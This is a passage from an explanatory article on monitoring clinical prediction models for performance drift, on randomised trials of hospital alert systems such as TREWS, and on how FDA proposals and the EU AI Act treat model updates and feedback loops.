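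They tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and left it unchanged after that. They defined standard care as fewer than two anti-nausea drugs and set the alarm limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. The shape of the chart suggests that the change began in May 2020, early in the pandemic.

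Feng and colleagues list three possible reasons: different patients were having surgery, the virus had affected many people's health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The last may have caused a false alarm of the kind the method is meant to prevent. They assumed that treatment depended only on the model's score, but they ran a simulation on old records, and no anaesthetist had seen a score. If the department's new rules changed which patients got fewer than two drugs, the risk among those patients could have changed without any change in patients' underlying risk.

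They also tested a version that retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart showed no change in calibration. But monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the two charts do not compare the fixed and retrained models over the same period.

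### What to monitor

The readmission study compares several definitions of a decline. One chart tracks average predictive values, corrected by weighting, and another tracks them within chosen subgroups. A third checks whether predictions are too extreme for any subgroup, such as a predicted risk of 80% where the true risk is 60%. It needs no weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received. Feng and colleagues simulated a 10 or 20 percentage point rise in true risk, either for everyone or for roughly a third or two-fifths of patients.

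The third chart was consistently the best of the three at detecting these changes. An uncorrected chart was the fastest when the risk rose for everybody, partly because its reading had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Randomising treatment helped only when the change affected the treatment doctors seldom chose, because randomising gave more patients that treatment. Randomising slowed detection when the change affected the usual treatment.

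The most sensitive chart's alarms are hard to interpret because they may come from a problem in a very small group or from poor calibration that was there from the start. A hospital also has to choose the subgroups in advance. These charts show whether the predictions are still right, but none of them measures the deployment effect. Feng and colleagues note that estimating a system's overall effect on patients would take a different form of randomisation.

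### Randomising the model itself

In a randomised trial, chance decides where the model is used. Schuler and colleagues point out that alert systems suit such trials well. The software scores every patient but suppresses the alerts in the control group. The difference in outcomes between the groups is the deployment effect, and measuring it doesn't require a domain pivot or a causal graph. Counting the alerts in the treatment group shows how much work the system creates. Researchers can also compare two models by randomising which one triggers the alerts.

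Randomising individual patients has a weakness when the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who has seen a hundred alerts may start to recognise such patients unaided, and the control group then benefits from the model too. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole wards or hospitals. This makes it the strongest design for a model that works by changing how staff behave, but it needs more patients because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributes m patients and a share r of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals, the number of patients has to grow by a factor of

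1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 100 patients per hospital and r = 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

There is some evidence that staff learn in this way. In their paper on nausea, Feng and colleagues describe the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which predicts septic shock. How readily clinicians responded to its alerts depended on their earlier experience with it. The alerts made them order the first antibiotics more often and sooner, and a prospective study at several hospitals linked the system to fewer deaths in hospital and less organ failure. But the study did not randomise use of the system, so differences between patients whose doctors responded promptly and other patients may explain part of the result.

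For systems that issue a new prediction every hour, old records are an especially poor substitute for a trial. An alert at 3 a.m. changes the patient's treatment, which changes the blood pressure the model uses at 4 a.m. After 12 hourly predictions, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of alerts, and records from before deployment contain only the sequence with no alerts. Schuler and colleagues show that a common way of scoring these models, which counts every hour as a separate case, does not estimate anything useful without very strong assumptions. Counting only the first alert for each patient gives an upper limit on the number of outcomes the system could prevent. It also gives the correct number of alerts if staff ignore all later ones.

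Trials are slow and expensive, and doctors may be unwilling to withhold a system they believe in. A trial measures the effect of one version of a model, with one threshold and one group of staff, compared with the care those hospitals gave before. If the hospital retrains the model a year later, the old result does not cover the new version. In the three-period example, a trial in the second period would have found a large benefit just before the update that removed it. A small permanent hold-out set would reveal the loss, because outcomes would become the same for patients inside and outside it.

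### Guidance and regulation

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that developers should judge models by their effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes, not by whether they stay accurate. They also consider it potentially dangerous to develop a model from past patient records without regard to how doctors treated those patients.

Regulators have paid more attention to updating than to outcomes. When Liley and colleagues revised their paper in February 2021, European procedures covered only fixed scores and treated an updated score as a new product that needed its own evaluation. In 2019, the FDA had proposed allowing updates if the manufacturer defined a way to monitor performance. Liley and colleagues called that proposal "potentially seriously flawed", because an update can look necessary precisely when the existing score is working. FDA staff later co-wrote both papers on corrected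 monitoring, although the papers do not represent the agency's official position.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against such loops. This rule fits the score in the three-period example well if the system retrains itself. It does not cover the radiotherapy model, which caused 100 deaths, because that model did not learn after its release.
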